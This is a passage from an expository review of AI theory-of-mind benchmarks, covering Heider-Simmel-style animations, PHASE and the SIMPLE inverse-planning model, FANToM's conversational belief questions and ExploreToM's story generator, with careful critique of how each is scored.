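Reversing the order of events barely changed the models' scores. Heider and Simmel's viewers also saw human actions in the reversed film, but they told different stories about it, so a model that followed the order of events should have scored lower for appropriateness. However, the models' appropriateness scores on the mental-interaction clips were already low and had little room to fall.

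A single still kept about three-quarters of the intention score for mental interaction (1.96 of 2.65), and Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the signal may come from the arrangement of the triangles in one picture. But with one still, the models gave the coaxing and chasing clips almost the same intention score, so they seem instead to have defaulted to a moderate interaction whatever the clip showed. Adding stills separated the types by raising the score for mental interaction and lowering it for random drift. The extra stills worked equally well in reverse, which suggests that the models used the triangles' positions across the stills but made little use of their order.

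That fits the objection that viewers can pass animation tasks by recognising a type of motion without representing anyone's mind. The models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect how little the models could recover from the stills rather than how they reason about minds. Five of the nine models gave the three clip types intention scores in the expected order when the grid included numbers, but none did when Zhang and colleagues removed them.

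### Models as judges

People scored the human descriptions from 2002, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B scored the models' descriptions. Like human raters, the three judges were given each clip's type and a one-sentence summary of its plot, such as "the large triangle coaxes the small triangle out of the box". They were not told which model had written the description.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on 14 texts with known scores: five transcripts of people's descriptions and nine sample phrases from the rubric. All three judges scored every text within half a point of the expected range. But the texts come from published papers that may have been in the judges' training data, and no person scored any of the descriptions written by the nine models. Human raters do not agree perfectly either. In *Judging meaning*, two independent markers reached a Cohen's kappa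 of 0.70 on these animations, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some judges came from the same company as the models they scored and might have favoured them. This applied to 60 of the 324 combinations of model, clip and judge, and excluding them did not change the median intention score for any clip type.

An earlier version of the judges' instructions also gave typical adults' expected score on each type of clip. Zhang and colleagues removed this because it pulled the scores towards the figure they wanted to compare them with. The average intention score on the mental-interaction clips then fell from 2.46 to 2.31. In their abstract, they still describe the models as "more than three times closer" to the autistic average, which matches the discarded scores (1.98 / 0.64 = 3.1) better than the final ones (2.13 / 0.73 = 2.9).

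### Animations made by a planner

An animator designed the movements in a Frith-Happé clip to show an interaction such as coaxing. For *PHASE*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) instead generated the motion from goals. Each of their 500 clips lasts 10 to 25 seconds and shows two "agents", one red and one green, in a flat space seen from above. The space contains walls, up to two coloured balls, and a coloured square in each corner as a landmark.

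To make a clip, the program first picks one of 90 layouts and each agent's size, strength and goal. Goals include reaching a landmark, taking a ball to one, and helping or hindering the other agent. The program represents helping and hindering with a number, α. With α = 0 an agent pursues its own goal, with α = 1 it gains when the other agent succeeds, and with α = −1 it gains when the other agent fails.

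The program then repeats a cycle. Each agent detects only what is in a cone in front of it and whatever it touches, so it keeps 50 guesses about where everything else might be. A planner uses these guesses to choose a subgoal, such as getting hold of the ball, and then an action, such as turning or pushing forward. A physics engine then works out the collisions and how far a weak agent can drag a heavy ball.

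A planner generates the agents' behaviour, whereas people drew the earlier scenes of coaxing and chasing. In one clip, the green agent is too weak to move a pink ball and the red one comes over to help. To check that the agents behave plausibly, Netanyahu and colleagues had three people steer them by keyboard through 100 matching situations. Other participants rated how likely people were to behave that way, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.06 for the human-steered clips and 3.98 for the planner's.

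Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, reused the same clips with a list of 36 possible goals. In 32 of them, one of the two balls or two agents ends up at or away from one of four landmarks. The other four are getting to or away from the red or the green agent. Random guessing from the full list would be right 2.8% of the time. The test-taker also says whether the agents' relation is friendly, neutral or adversarial, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

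| Scenario | The agents' goals | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | They share a goal | Friendly |
| Independent | Their goals differ but don't conflict | Neutral |
| Competing | They want different things for the same object | Adversarial |
| Opposing | One wants to stop the other | Adversarial |

### Inferring goals by simulating them

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make its observed actions most likely. Gordon's program for Triangle-COPA reasoned in a similar direction, from events to explanations, but relied on handwritten axioms about what angry characters do. SIMPLE, the model that Netanyahu and colleagues built for PHASE, uses simulation. It guesses the goals, runs the planner and the physics engine to see how the agents would move if the guess were right, and compares the result with the clip. The formula is:

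P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) × P(g₁) × P(g₂) × P(α₁₂, α₂₁) × P(f₁) × P(f₂)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The observed paths of the agents and balls through the clip |
| h | One complete guess about both agents' goals, attitudes and strengths |
| P(h \| s) | How probable the guess is, given the clip |
| P(s \| h) | How well a simulation based on the guess reproduces the clip |
| P(g₁), P(g₂) | How probable each agent's goal is before seeing the clip |
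| P(α₁₂, α₂₁) | How probable the agents' attitudes to each other are beforehand |
| P(f₁), P(f₂) | How probable each agent's strength is beforehand |

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the products into probabilities, SIMPLE divides each by the total for all the guesses it considers. The term P(s | h) has a formula of its own:

P(s | h) = exp(−β × the sum over all time steps of the distance between observed and simulated positions)

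A perfect simulation has a total distance of zero and scores 1. The score falls as the simulated paths get further from the real ones, and the constant β, which Ying and colleagues set to 0.05, determines how fast.

There are far too many combinations of goals, attitudes and strengths to simulate them all. SIMPLE starts with 15 guesses, favouring goals that the agents reached or approached. It then finds a stretch of the clip that a simulation matches poorly and uses that stretch to propose a new guess. It accepts or rejects the new guess at random, but is more likely to accept one that fits the clip well. It does this for six rounds.

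### Why a tug-of-war looks like teamwork

If the red agent drags a blue ball towards the yellow landmark while the green agent pulls the same ball towards the green landmark, the two agents stay close together and move with the ball, just as they would if they were carrying it together. A system that has learned to associate shared movement with friendliness will therefore label the scene friendly.

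SIMPLE simulates what would happen under each guess about the agents' goals and compares the result with the clip. If both agents wanted the ball at the yellow landmark, the ball would travel there fairly directly. In the clip, the ball lurches back and forth, so that simulation fits badly. In the invented example below, the three guesses have equal prior probabilities, and the red agent wants the ball at the yellow landmark in all of them.

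| Guess about the green agent | Total distance | P(s \| h) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ball at the green landmark (competing) | 20 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 0.57 |
| Wants the ball away from the yellow landmark (opposing) | 30 | exp(−1.5) = 0.223 | 0.35 |
| Wants the ball at the yellow landmark (collaborative) | 60 | exp(−3) = 0.050 | 0.08 |

SIMPLE finds the probability of a relation by adding up the probabilities of the guesses that imply it. Competing and opposing agents are both adversarial, so the probability of an adversarial relation is 0.57 + 0.35 = 0.92. The green agent's goal is much less certain, because it would pull in a similar way whether it wanted the ball somewhere else or wanted to spoil the red agent's plan.

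SIMPLE's results on the real clips follow this pattern. In competing scenarios it identified the relation 91% of the time but the goals only 59% of the time, often mistaking a competing goal for an opposing or an independent one. People got 76% of these goals right. SocialGNN, a neural network that learns from positions, speeds and contacts in training clips, often took the competing agents for collaborators and got none of their relations right. The percentages and their error ranges correspond to only 11 competing clips, or 22 goals, so they are imprecise, although SocialGNN's score of zero out of 11 is unlikely to be chance.

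### How people and models did on PHASE

Ying and colleagues tested 200 people on the 100 test clips, with 20 people judging each clip. On average, people identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations. They also agreed closely with one another. When Ying and colleagues repeatedly split them at random into two halves, the correlation between the halves' answers averaged 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations. The correlation for goals is probably higher because it covers 36 options for each of 200 goals, and both halves will agree that most of the 36 are wrong.

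In 2021 people seemed almost perfect, scoring 97% on goals and 99% on relations. Those figures are based on the most common answer to each clip, whereas the later ones are based on each person's answers separately. If 78% of viewers choose the right goal for every clip, the most common answer is always right, even though about one answer in five is wrong. The list of goals also changed.

How good SIMPLE looks depends on the human baseline. In 2021, it scored 87% for goals and 88% for relations, about ten points below viewers' most common answers on both tasks. In 2026, Ying and colleagues compared it with individual viewers and found no significant difference in relation accuracy for any of the four scenario types, and a significant difference in goal accuracy for only one. Some categories have so few clips that a real difference could easily go undetected. The individual score is the fairer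 comparison for a single model that gives one answer per clip.

SIMPLE had the highest overall accuracy of the models Ying and colleagues tested. Its probabilities also came closest to the spread of human answers, with correlations of 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. The correlations were all below 0.6 for SocialGNN, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of SIMPLE without physics. The version without physics recorded only facts such as "the agent is touching the ball". These were enough for it to recognise neutral relations in independent scenarios, but it got only 35% of the goals in those scenarios right.

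However, SIMPLE had a large advantage over the other models. It runs the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the clips, so it has a built-in model of how the agents make decisions. It also receives exact positions, while Gemini has to find the shapes in a video. Its success shows that the movements contain enough information to recover most of the goals, but inverse planning might not work as well on shapes animated by a person, or on people.

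Gemini's prompt explained the rules and listed all the goals, but the human participants also had a tutorial and a quiz to check that they understood how the agents worked. Gemini had to spread its probability over exactly ten goals for each agent, and the sample answer in the prompt gave the first few goals between 11% and 15% each. If Gemini copied that flat pattern, its correlation with people's answers would fall, but its accuracy would not, because accuracy depends only on its top choice. This Gemini model is also older than the two that described the triangles, so its scores don't show how those models would do on this task.

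The size of SocialGNN's training set is unclear. Ying and colleagues write that they trained it on "the 500 training videos in PHASE", but they also divide the 500 clips into 320 for training, 80 for validation and 100 for testing, as Netanyahu and colleagues did. The 500 is probably a slip for 320. If it were correct, SocialGNN would have been trained on the test clips and their answers, and its failure on the tug-of-war clips would be even more surprising.

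Pattern matching may still be part of how people do the task. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 adults while they watched PHASE clips. They compared the outputs of SocialGNN and SIMPLE with activity in two brain regions, one associated with perceiving interactions and the other with thinking about minds. In both regions, each model explained some activity that the other did not. The match with SocialGNN peaked in the early to middle part of a clip, then declined, while the match with SIMPLE grew towards the end. The timing analysis was exploratory, but it would make sense for viewers to form a quick impression from the motion and refine it as they work out what the agents want.

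### Whose answer counts as correct

The correct answer in PHASE is the goal that the program gave the agent, which a viewer can't always infer from the clip. If the red agent blocks the green one early on, the green agent may never get far enough to show which landmark it wanted. Ying and colleagues note that hindering often makes the target ambiguous once the agents touch. A viewer who names another plausible landmark is then marked wrong despite reasoning well. Comparing a model's probabilities with the full spread of human answers, as Ying and colleagues did, gives the model credit for being unsure where people are.

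The intended meaning of a Frith-Happé clip comes from its animator rather than a program, and viewers don't always see it. According to The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels*, the neuroscientist Emily Finn and colleagues analysed responses from 1,049 neurotypical adults to ten such clips. Nearly everyone agreed that triangles moving in straight lines like billiard balls were not interacting. Viewers disagreed about other clips, including one of an oblong resembling a fish and a circle with a line like a fishing rod, which they variously called social, not social or unclear. Finn questioned whether anyone can say which interpretations are correct.

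Agreement also depends on who made the clip. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, asked 97 people in Britain and Japan to act out words by moving triangles on a touchscreen, and then to interpret one another's animations. In Britain, non-autistic people were worse at interpreting animations by autistic people than those by other non-autistic people. The Japanese groups showed no such difference. Earlier research had found that autistic people struggled with clips by non-autistic animators and made jerkier movements when animating the same ideas. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution from Heider–Simmel style animations* links success at interpreting a clip to how similarly the viewer and the animator move.

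An appropriateness score therefore depends on the match between viewer and animator as well as on the viewer's skill. The autistic adults' average of 0.5 in the 2002 study may be partly due to the clips being made by people who move differently from them, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of impairment. Schuster and colleagues found the British mismatch for physical actions as well as mental states, so it may not be specific to theory of mind.

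A designer can avoid the dispute over how to label the agents' relation by asking for a prediction instead. In a second PHASE task, the test-taker sees the first five seconds of a clip and predicts where everything will be during the next five, and the prediction is checked against the rest of the clip. SIMPLE's predicted positions were off by 3.84 units on average, compared with just over 7 for two neural networks. Its error was larger when the agents were friendly or hostile (4.14) than when they ignored each other (3.39). However, a good prediction doesn't show whether the system inferred a goal or extended a familiar pattern of movement.

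### What two silent shapes leave out

Neither test requires viewers to say what anyone believes or to set aside a belief of their own. Viewers of a PHASE clip have to find each agent's goal, and viewers of a coaxing clip have to see that one triangle wants to change the other's mind. The agents in PHASE also know each other's goals from the start, so they can't misread each other's intentions or hide their own. This rules out much of what makes human rivalry and cooperation complicated.

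The simulator could support questions about belief with little extra work. An agent that hasn't seen a ball keeps guesses about where it might be and may search the wrong side of a wall. The program stores those guesses at every step, so a designer could ask where the green agent thinks the ball is and check the answer against the record, though neither PHASE paper includes such a question.

Other gaps need new material. Netanyahu and colleagues left emotional expression, communication and higher-order theory of mind for later work, and Ying and colleagues point out that flat shapes lack gaze and jointed bodies. The shapes also have no shared history like the one that affects the meaning of Dave's remark at the lunch. At the start of each PHASE clip, the relationship between the two shapes is only a number chosen by the program.

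Two agents also can't share a secret behind someone else's back, as Peter's colleagues do. That requires at least three agents and some way for information to reach one of them but not another.

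## Generated conversations in which someone leaves the room

In FANToM, the 2023 benchmark of generated conversations, a group of people chat, one of them leaves for a while, and the others keep talking. The test-taker then answers questions about who knows what. The situation resembles the Sally-Anne play, but information spreads through talk, so the test-taker has to track what each person has heard instead of where a marble is.

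### From a topic to a question

Kim and colleagues generated the conversations from scripts. Each script combines a topic, such as pets, with a shuffled list of subtopics, such as breeds and favourite food, and two or three characters. The language model InstructGPT then writes the first part of the conversation from a prompt that says the characters are meeting for the first time and gives the first subtopic.

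For each new subtopic, the script randomly chooses characters to leave or join, with at most five present at once. It gives each departing character one of 64 prepared reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter. InstructGPT must state the departure explicitly, and it must announce the character's return without mentioning details of the earlier conversation. Otherwise the others might tell the returning character what they discussed, which would remove the information asymmetry.

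The script determines who is in the room, and a second model, GPT-4, identifies what the absent character missed. It lists what people said before the character came back and did not repeat afterwards, then writes three factual questions about it. It answers each question twice, once from the part of the conversation the character missed and once from the part they took part in. Kim and colleagues started with factual questions because language models had struggled to write theory-of-mind questions directly.

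### Linda's dog and Kailey's coffee

In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, David and Sally hear that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are discussing, and nobody mentions the breed again.

The factual question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The part of the conversation that Kailey missed gives the answer "a golden retriever", and the part she heard gives no information about the breed. GPT-4 rewrites these answers as two candidate beliefs, of which the second is correct: Kailey believes that Linda has a golden retriever, or Kailey does not know the breed. All six types of question use this same fact.

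| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with both candidate beliefs | She doesn't know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer to it? | Yes |
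| Access, list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Access, yes/no | Does Sally know that Linda has a golden retriever? | Yes |

The benchmark asks the yes/no questions about every character, so the test-taker also has to say that Kailey does not know. The answerability questions take one more step than the access questions, because the test-taker has to find the breed before working out who heard it. A list gets no partial credit, so leaving out David or adding Kailey makes the whole answer wrong.

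Kailey lacks a fact that the test-taker has but, unlike Sally, she has no false belief. Her lack of that fact is enough to meet Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging requirement.

To score a free answer, a program converts it and the two candidate beliefs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checks which candidate is closer to the answer. A nonsensical answer, such as a string of repeated names, can pass this check by chance, so Kim and colleagues also measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

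By design, the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right answers do. The transcript contains "golden retriever" but probably never states that Kailey doesn't know the breed, so a model that picks the option most like the text will get the question wrong. A model could still use the opposite shortcut and get this question right by always picking the option with less detail from the transcript.

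The protection is weaker in another published item, where both options echo the transcript. Gina is away when Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that upbeat songs get her going when she exercises. The official answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs, but a reasonable person might say that Gina doesn't know what got Anna through those workouts.

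### Size and human checks

FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions, built on 703 facts. Just over half are yes/no questions, because these are repeated for each character. Each question comes in a short setting, which includes only the part of the conversation around one character's absence and return (13.8 turns on average), and a full setting, which includes the whole conversation (24.5 turns on average).

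Three crowd workers from a pool of 32 who had passed a qualification test read each conversation. Ten conversations received at least one vote for being incoherent, though none received a majority. Kim and colleagues revised all ten. They also had workers check the answers to the two-option belief questions, and removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. They describe no similar check of the lists.

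### How the all-correct score works

FANToM's main score gives credit for a set of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly, much like ToMi's story accuracy. To compare models with people, Kim and colleagues use a version that leaves out the free-answer questions, so it covers five of the six question types.

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The benchmark's actual sets are longer, averaging about twelve questions if its totals are divided by its 703 facts. That average consists of about two multiple-choice belief questions, two list questions and nearly eight yes/no questions.

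| Correct on each question | All five correct | All twelve correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 7% |
| 90% | 59% | 28% |
| 95% | 77% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% |

An all-correct score of 28% could therefore come from a model that usually works out who knows what but gets one question in ten wrong, or from one that answers 28% of the sets perfectly and fails completely on the rest. The score alone doesn't show whether a model is inconsistent or lacks the ability in most cases.

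Kim and colleagues reply that they designed all six types of question to depend on working out who is aware of the information, so a model that has done this should get every question right. If a model answers some correctly and fails others, they take the inconsistency as evidence that it hasn't worked this out, and call its success "illusory" theory of mind.

Their own results allow a rough test of how far the errors go together.

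### The results in 2023

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models and also gave 32 sets to eleven student volunteers. The table shows the results for short conversations. The two GPT-4 rows are for the same version of the model, tested in different months with the added instruction to think step by step. The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5, a smaller model, on FANToM conversations and tested it on topics left out of the fine-tuning.

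| | Belief, two options | All answerability | All access | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 80.6 | 40.2 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4, October 2023 | 74.7 | 31.4 | 41.1 | 14.8 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 93.4 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 53.7 |

If GPT-4's errors in June had been independent across the three groups of questions, it would have got everything right on at most 0.806 × 0.402 × 0.577 = 18.7% of the sets. If it had failed on the same sets each time, the figure would have been 40.2%, its lowest score on any of the three groups. The actual figure was 26.6%, which is closer to the one for independent errors. GPT-4 was evidently not working out once who had heard what and then applying the result to every question, so much of its low score reflects inconsistency.

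The fine-tuned Flan-T5, by contrast, got everything right on 53.7% of the sets, barely below its lowest group score of 54.4%, so its failures in the three groups were almost all on the same sets. It got 78.7% of the answerability lists right, compared with 55.9% for lists and yes/no questions together. On many sets, it named the right people in the list but gave a wrong yes or no about one of them.

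The human baseline is high but imprecise, since people got everything right on 28 of the 32 sets, which gives a 95% interval (by the Wilson method) of about 72% to 95%. People also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask them the yes/no questions, considering these redundant for anyone who had already given the lists. But the gap between people and GPT-4 in 2023 was far too large to be due to either problem.

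Comparing scores from different papers is risky, even when the model's version number is the same, because GPT-4's score fell from 26.6% to 14.8% in four months. Conversation length also affected the results, with the June score dropping from 26.6% to 15.4% when the full conversations were used.

In the lists, models more often included someone who had missed the information than left out someone who had heard it. Thinking step by step made the first error less common but, for most models, made the second more common.

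Most models did slightly better on second-order belief questions than on first-order ones. GPT-4 in June, without step-by-step instructions, got 66.7% of the second-order questions and 63.8% of the first-order questions right. The second-order question "What does David think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" has the same answer as the first-order question about Kailey's belief, because David saw Kailey leave and knows that she missed the news. In the keyhole version of the Sally-Anne play, by contrast, Anne doesn't know that Sally is watching, so the two questions have different answers. Because the other characters see people leave, FANToM's second-order questions may be easier than their wording suggests.

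### Reasoning models and step-by-step prompts

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) compares reasoning models with others and includes a newer set of all-correct scores. The researchers ran their own psychological tests but took the FANToM figures from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), because running the benchmarks again would have cost too much. The models are therefore from 2024 and early 2025. The last column of the table comes from the 2025 paper and is not in the 2026 one.

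| Model | Standard prompt | With step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 44.4 | – |
| o1, high effort (reasoning) | 37.9 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 37.9 | – |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 1.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B preview (reasoning) | 0.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 1.9 |

De Haan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better on FANToM because they are more consistent, and the all-correct rule penalizes inconsistency. They attribute the improvement to greater robustness in finding answers that models could already reach, not to a new kind of theory of mind. The last column supports part of this argument, since GPT-4o almost quadrupled its score when told to think step by step and came close to o1-preview. But that result also shows that training a model to reason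 was not necessary for the gain, and the scores of o3-mini and QwQ show that it was not sufficient.

The top scores are close. The 2025 test used 64 short conversations with 1,086 questions, but most of its percentages are multiples of 1/53 or 1/54, which suggests that about 53 or 54 sets of questions counted towards the main score. If so, o1-preview answered every question correctly in 24 sets, and GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt did so in 22.

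The reasoning models also received extra instructions on how to format their answers. Kim and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that scores were significantly lower without these instructions. Some apparent failures of theory of mind on this benchmark may therefore be answers that the scoring program can't parse, and one such answer is enough to fail a set.

### Quick answers from newer models

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for twelve models on nine benchmarks, including 1,805 questions from FANToM. The paper focuses on Jev, a "typed decision model", which picks one of the options it is given and assigns a probability to each, rather than writing text. Most of the other models are small or low-cost language models, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

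The test setup left the models little room to reason. Each request contained one question and an instruction to return only the letter of an option. Most models could write no more than 32 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5.6 Luna had no such limit but ran at low effort, and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran with its thinking mode off.

Chung and colleagues scored each question separately, so their percentages are not comparable with the all-correct scores. They used only FANToM questions with two options, leaving out those that ask for lists or free answers. The table shows Jev and six of the language models.

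| Model | Who knows (1,446 questions) | Belief (227) | Control (132) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.3 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6 | 35.2 | 94.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0 | 21.6 | 95.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4 | 24.2 | 97.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70.3 | 38.3 | 86.4 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.0 | 39.6 | 86.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 28.2 | 90.9 | 58.8 |
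| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-5.6 Luna got 97.7% of the control questions right, so it had little trouble finding facts in the conversations. It got only 24.2% of the belief questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been choosing the wrong option systematically. The most likely reason is that the wrong option repeats what the transcript says, which Kim and colleagues built into the test. Several models from 2023 also favored the wrong option. InstructGPT got only 17.7% of the belief questions right, although thinking step by step raised its score to 39.8%.

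This weakness doesn't show in the total score because 80% of the questions ask who knows something, and those are easier than they look. In the dog example, three of the four characters know the breed, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 75%. GPT-4o mini's 82.0% is only seven points higher. Readers would need the share of "yes" answers in the sample to judge these scores, but Chung and colleagues don't report it.

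Jev was the only one of the twelve models to score above 50% on the belief questions, but it did worse than most of the others on the controls. This is possibly because Jev tends to choose options in which less is known. That would raise its score when a character has missed something and lower it when the conversation contains the answer.

It is also not entirely clear how much text the models had to read. Chung and colleagues say they used FANToM's short conversations, but they report a median length of 566 words. FANToM's average number of turns, multiplied by its average of 21.9 words per turn, gives about 302 words for the short conversations and 537 for the full ones.

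### What the re-annotation shows about the answer key

Chung and colleagues also checked some of the official answers. Three postgraduate co-authors answered 249 questions without seeing the key. At least two of them chose the same single answer to 219 questions, and that answer matched the key every time.

The result on these 219 questions is weak evidence about whether FANToM's answer key is right. The questions come from several benchmarks, with no separate figure for FANToM, and Jev's answers to all of them had already matched the key. Such a sample would tend to leave out questions with a wrong key, because a sensible answer to them counts as an error. On the other 30 questions, no single answer had a majority among the annotators.

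The students' answers from 2023 are better evidence, because they matched the official answer on 93.8% of the two-option belief questions after the crowd workers had removed bad ones. The students covered only 32 sets, so re-annotating all of FANToM would be a useful check on items like the one about Gina and the upbeat songs.

### Building each character's view

Models of 2026 can do well on FANToM's belief questions, despite low scores on quick answers. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of up to 97.5% on 324 of these questions with a method called RecToM. The language model first turns each utterance into an event and identifies which events a character could observe. RecToM then removes the events the character missed, carries earlier beliefs forward, and has the model answer from what remains.

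For the second-order question about Kailey, RecToM would build David's view of the conversation and then build Kailey's view inside it. Kailey's view leaves out everything she missed, so a question about her belief becomes a factual question about a shorter conversation.

Lei and colleagues specify for each benchmark what counts as observable, so they do part of the work themselves instead of leaving it to the model. Their result shows that FANToM's questions become much easier once someone supplies the rule that people know what happened in their presence, but not that a model would find the right rule for a new situation by itself.

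Training on similar material may help too. In *OSCTOM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on generated stories about conflicting beliefs and report that it scored 76.0% on FANToM. The untuned base model scored 66.0%, but the fine-tuning started from a different, instruction-trained version, so the ten-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

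Srishty and colleagues don't say which of FANToM's question types they used or how they scored them. They contrast their 76.0% with 0.2% for a model trained on ExploreToM, another set of generated stories. The 0.2% looks like an all-correct score and the 76.0% like an average over separate questions. If so, the comparison is meaningless. The choice of questions also matters a lot. The instruction-trained Llama model got 58.8% of all Chung and colleagues' questions right, but only 28.2% of those about belief.

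### What a transcript with announced exits leaves out

FANToM equates knowing something with being present when it was said. David counts as knowing the breed because he was there when it came up, though a real person might have been looking at his phone or might have forgotten. Kailey counts as ignorant because she was out of the room, though a real person might have overheard from the coffee machine or noticed a photograph of the dog. A character can also be present for only part of a discussion. Lei and colleagues describe an error in which their method treats a character who heard only the end of a discussion as having heard all of it.

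The exits are unusually easy to spot because characters say when they are leaving and when they are back. A model can find the part a character missed by looking for those two remarks. People at a party often leave a conversation without saying so, or stay in the room and turn to talk to someone else.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their characters are always strangers making small talk. This keeps the answer key simple, since people who have just met can't already know about each other's pets. What friends know also depends on earlier conversations that aren't in the transcript. Friends would also probably tell Kailey what she had missed, which the prompts prevent.

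The characters in FANToM have no reason to hide anything either. Kailey misses the news by accident, whereas Peter's colleagues at the lunch keep Karin's resignation from him. FANToM's questions can cover whether Peter knows about the resignation, but not why nobody tells him or what Dave is doing when he answers "Oh, Karin, surely."

The model being tested also gets a complete transcript that names the speaker of every line, whereas someone at a real gathering hears only some of the talk and may have to ask what others know. *AURA*, a system that has a language model seek out missing information before it answers, brought no benefit on a sample of 400 FANToM questions. *AURA* (2026) attributes this to the whole conversation already being in the model's input.

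Finally, a FANToM-style transcript of the lunch would record Dave's words but not his voice, face or gestures. Kim and colleagues point out that experimenters usually run the Sally-Anne test face to face, where visual cues affect how people perform.

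## Other ways to generate dialogues with known answers

FANToM's answer key depends on a record of who was in the room and on a language model that picks out what the absent person missed. Three later benchmarks get their keys in other ways. In ExploreToM, a program tracks every character's beliefs. In ToMATO, language models write down what their characters are thinking. In DIAMONDs, two models calculate the answer from a script.

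### A program that keeps track of beliefs

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds stories from a fixed set of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, alter it (by salting an apple, for instance), tell one person or the whole room about a change, or chat about a topic. A language model suggests the names, rooms, objects and topics, but does not work out the answers.

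The program stores the true state of the world, what each character believes about it, and what each character believes the others believe. Every action has rules for updating all three. When an object moves, the characters in the room learn its new location and know that the others present have learned it too. Characters outside the room assume nothing has changed.

The table applies these rules to four steps from one of the published stories. When the story starts, David and Sarah are in a study room with a prototype model. The last row is a variation on step 4.

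| Step | Real place | David believes | Sarah believes | David thinks Sarah believes | Sarah thinks David believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sarah puts the model in the cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| 2. David leaves | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| 3. Mark comes in | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| 4. Mark moves the model to the chest | Chest | Cabinet | Chest | Cabinet | Cabinet |
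| 4, with David secretly watching | Chest | Chest | Chest | Chest | Cabinet |

After step 4, David is wrong about where the model is and about where Sarah, who saw the move, thinks it is. If David secretly watches the move, he is right about both, but Sarah wrongly thinks he doesn't know about it, like Anne in the keyhole version of the Sally-Anne play. The program can also make someone in the room miss an action because they are distracted, while everyone else assumes they saw it.

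GPT-4o got the original story wrong. It answered that Sarah would look in the cabinet, although she was in the room when Mark moved the model. One possible reason is that in the Sally-Anne play, the person who puts the object away misses the move.

Someone has to write the rules for each type of action by hand, but one set of rules covers many actions. Peeling an apple and dipping it in chocolate have the same effect on beliefs, because anyone who looks at the apple later can see the change. Poisoning the apple is more like moving it to another drawer, since only witnesses know about it.

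The answers are certain only if the reader accepts the rules, such as the rule that people in a room notice everything unless the story says otherwise. Readers seem to accept them, since human answers matched the program's 99% of the time in a check of 100 questions on 12 stories.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Most stories made from random actions are poor tests. When Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 at random for each of several settings, between 69% and 87% contained no question whose answer depended on which character it was about. The program therefore searches for difficult stories with a method called A*, which always extends the most promising partial story first. It gives each partial story s a number:

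f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly, and h(s) is 0.1 times the share of 50 random continuations that fail to meet the designer's conditions, such as having three characters and two rooms. The program extends stories with lower totals first. A story on which the model scores 40%, with 20 of the 50 continuations failing, gets 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. The program would extend it before a story that gets 0.5 because the model scores 50% and every continuation meets the conditions.

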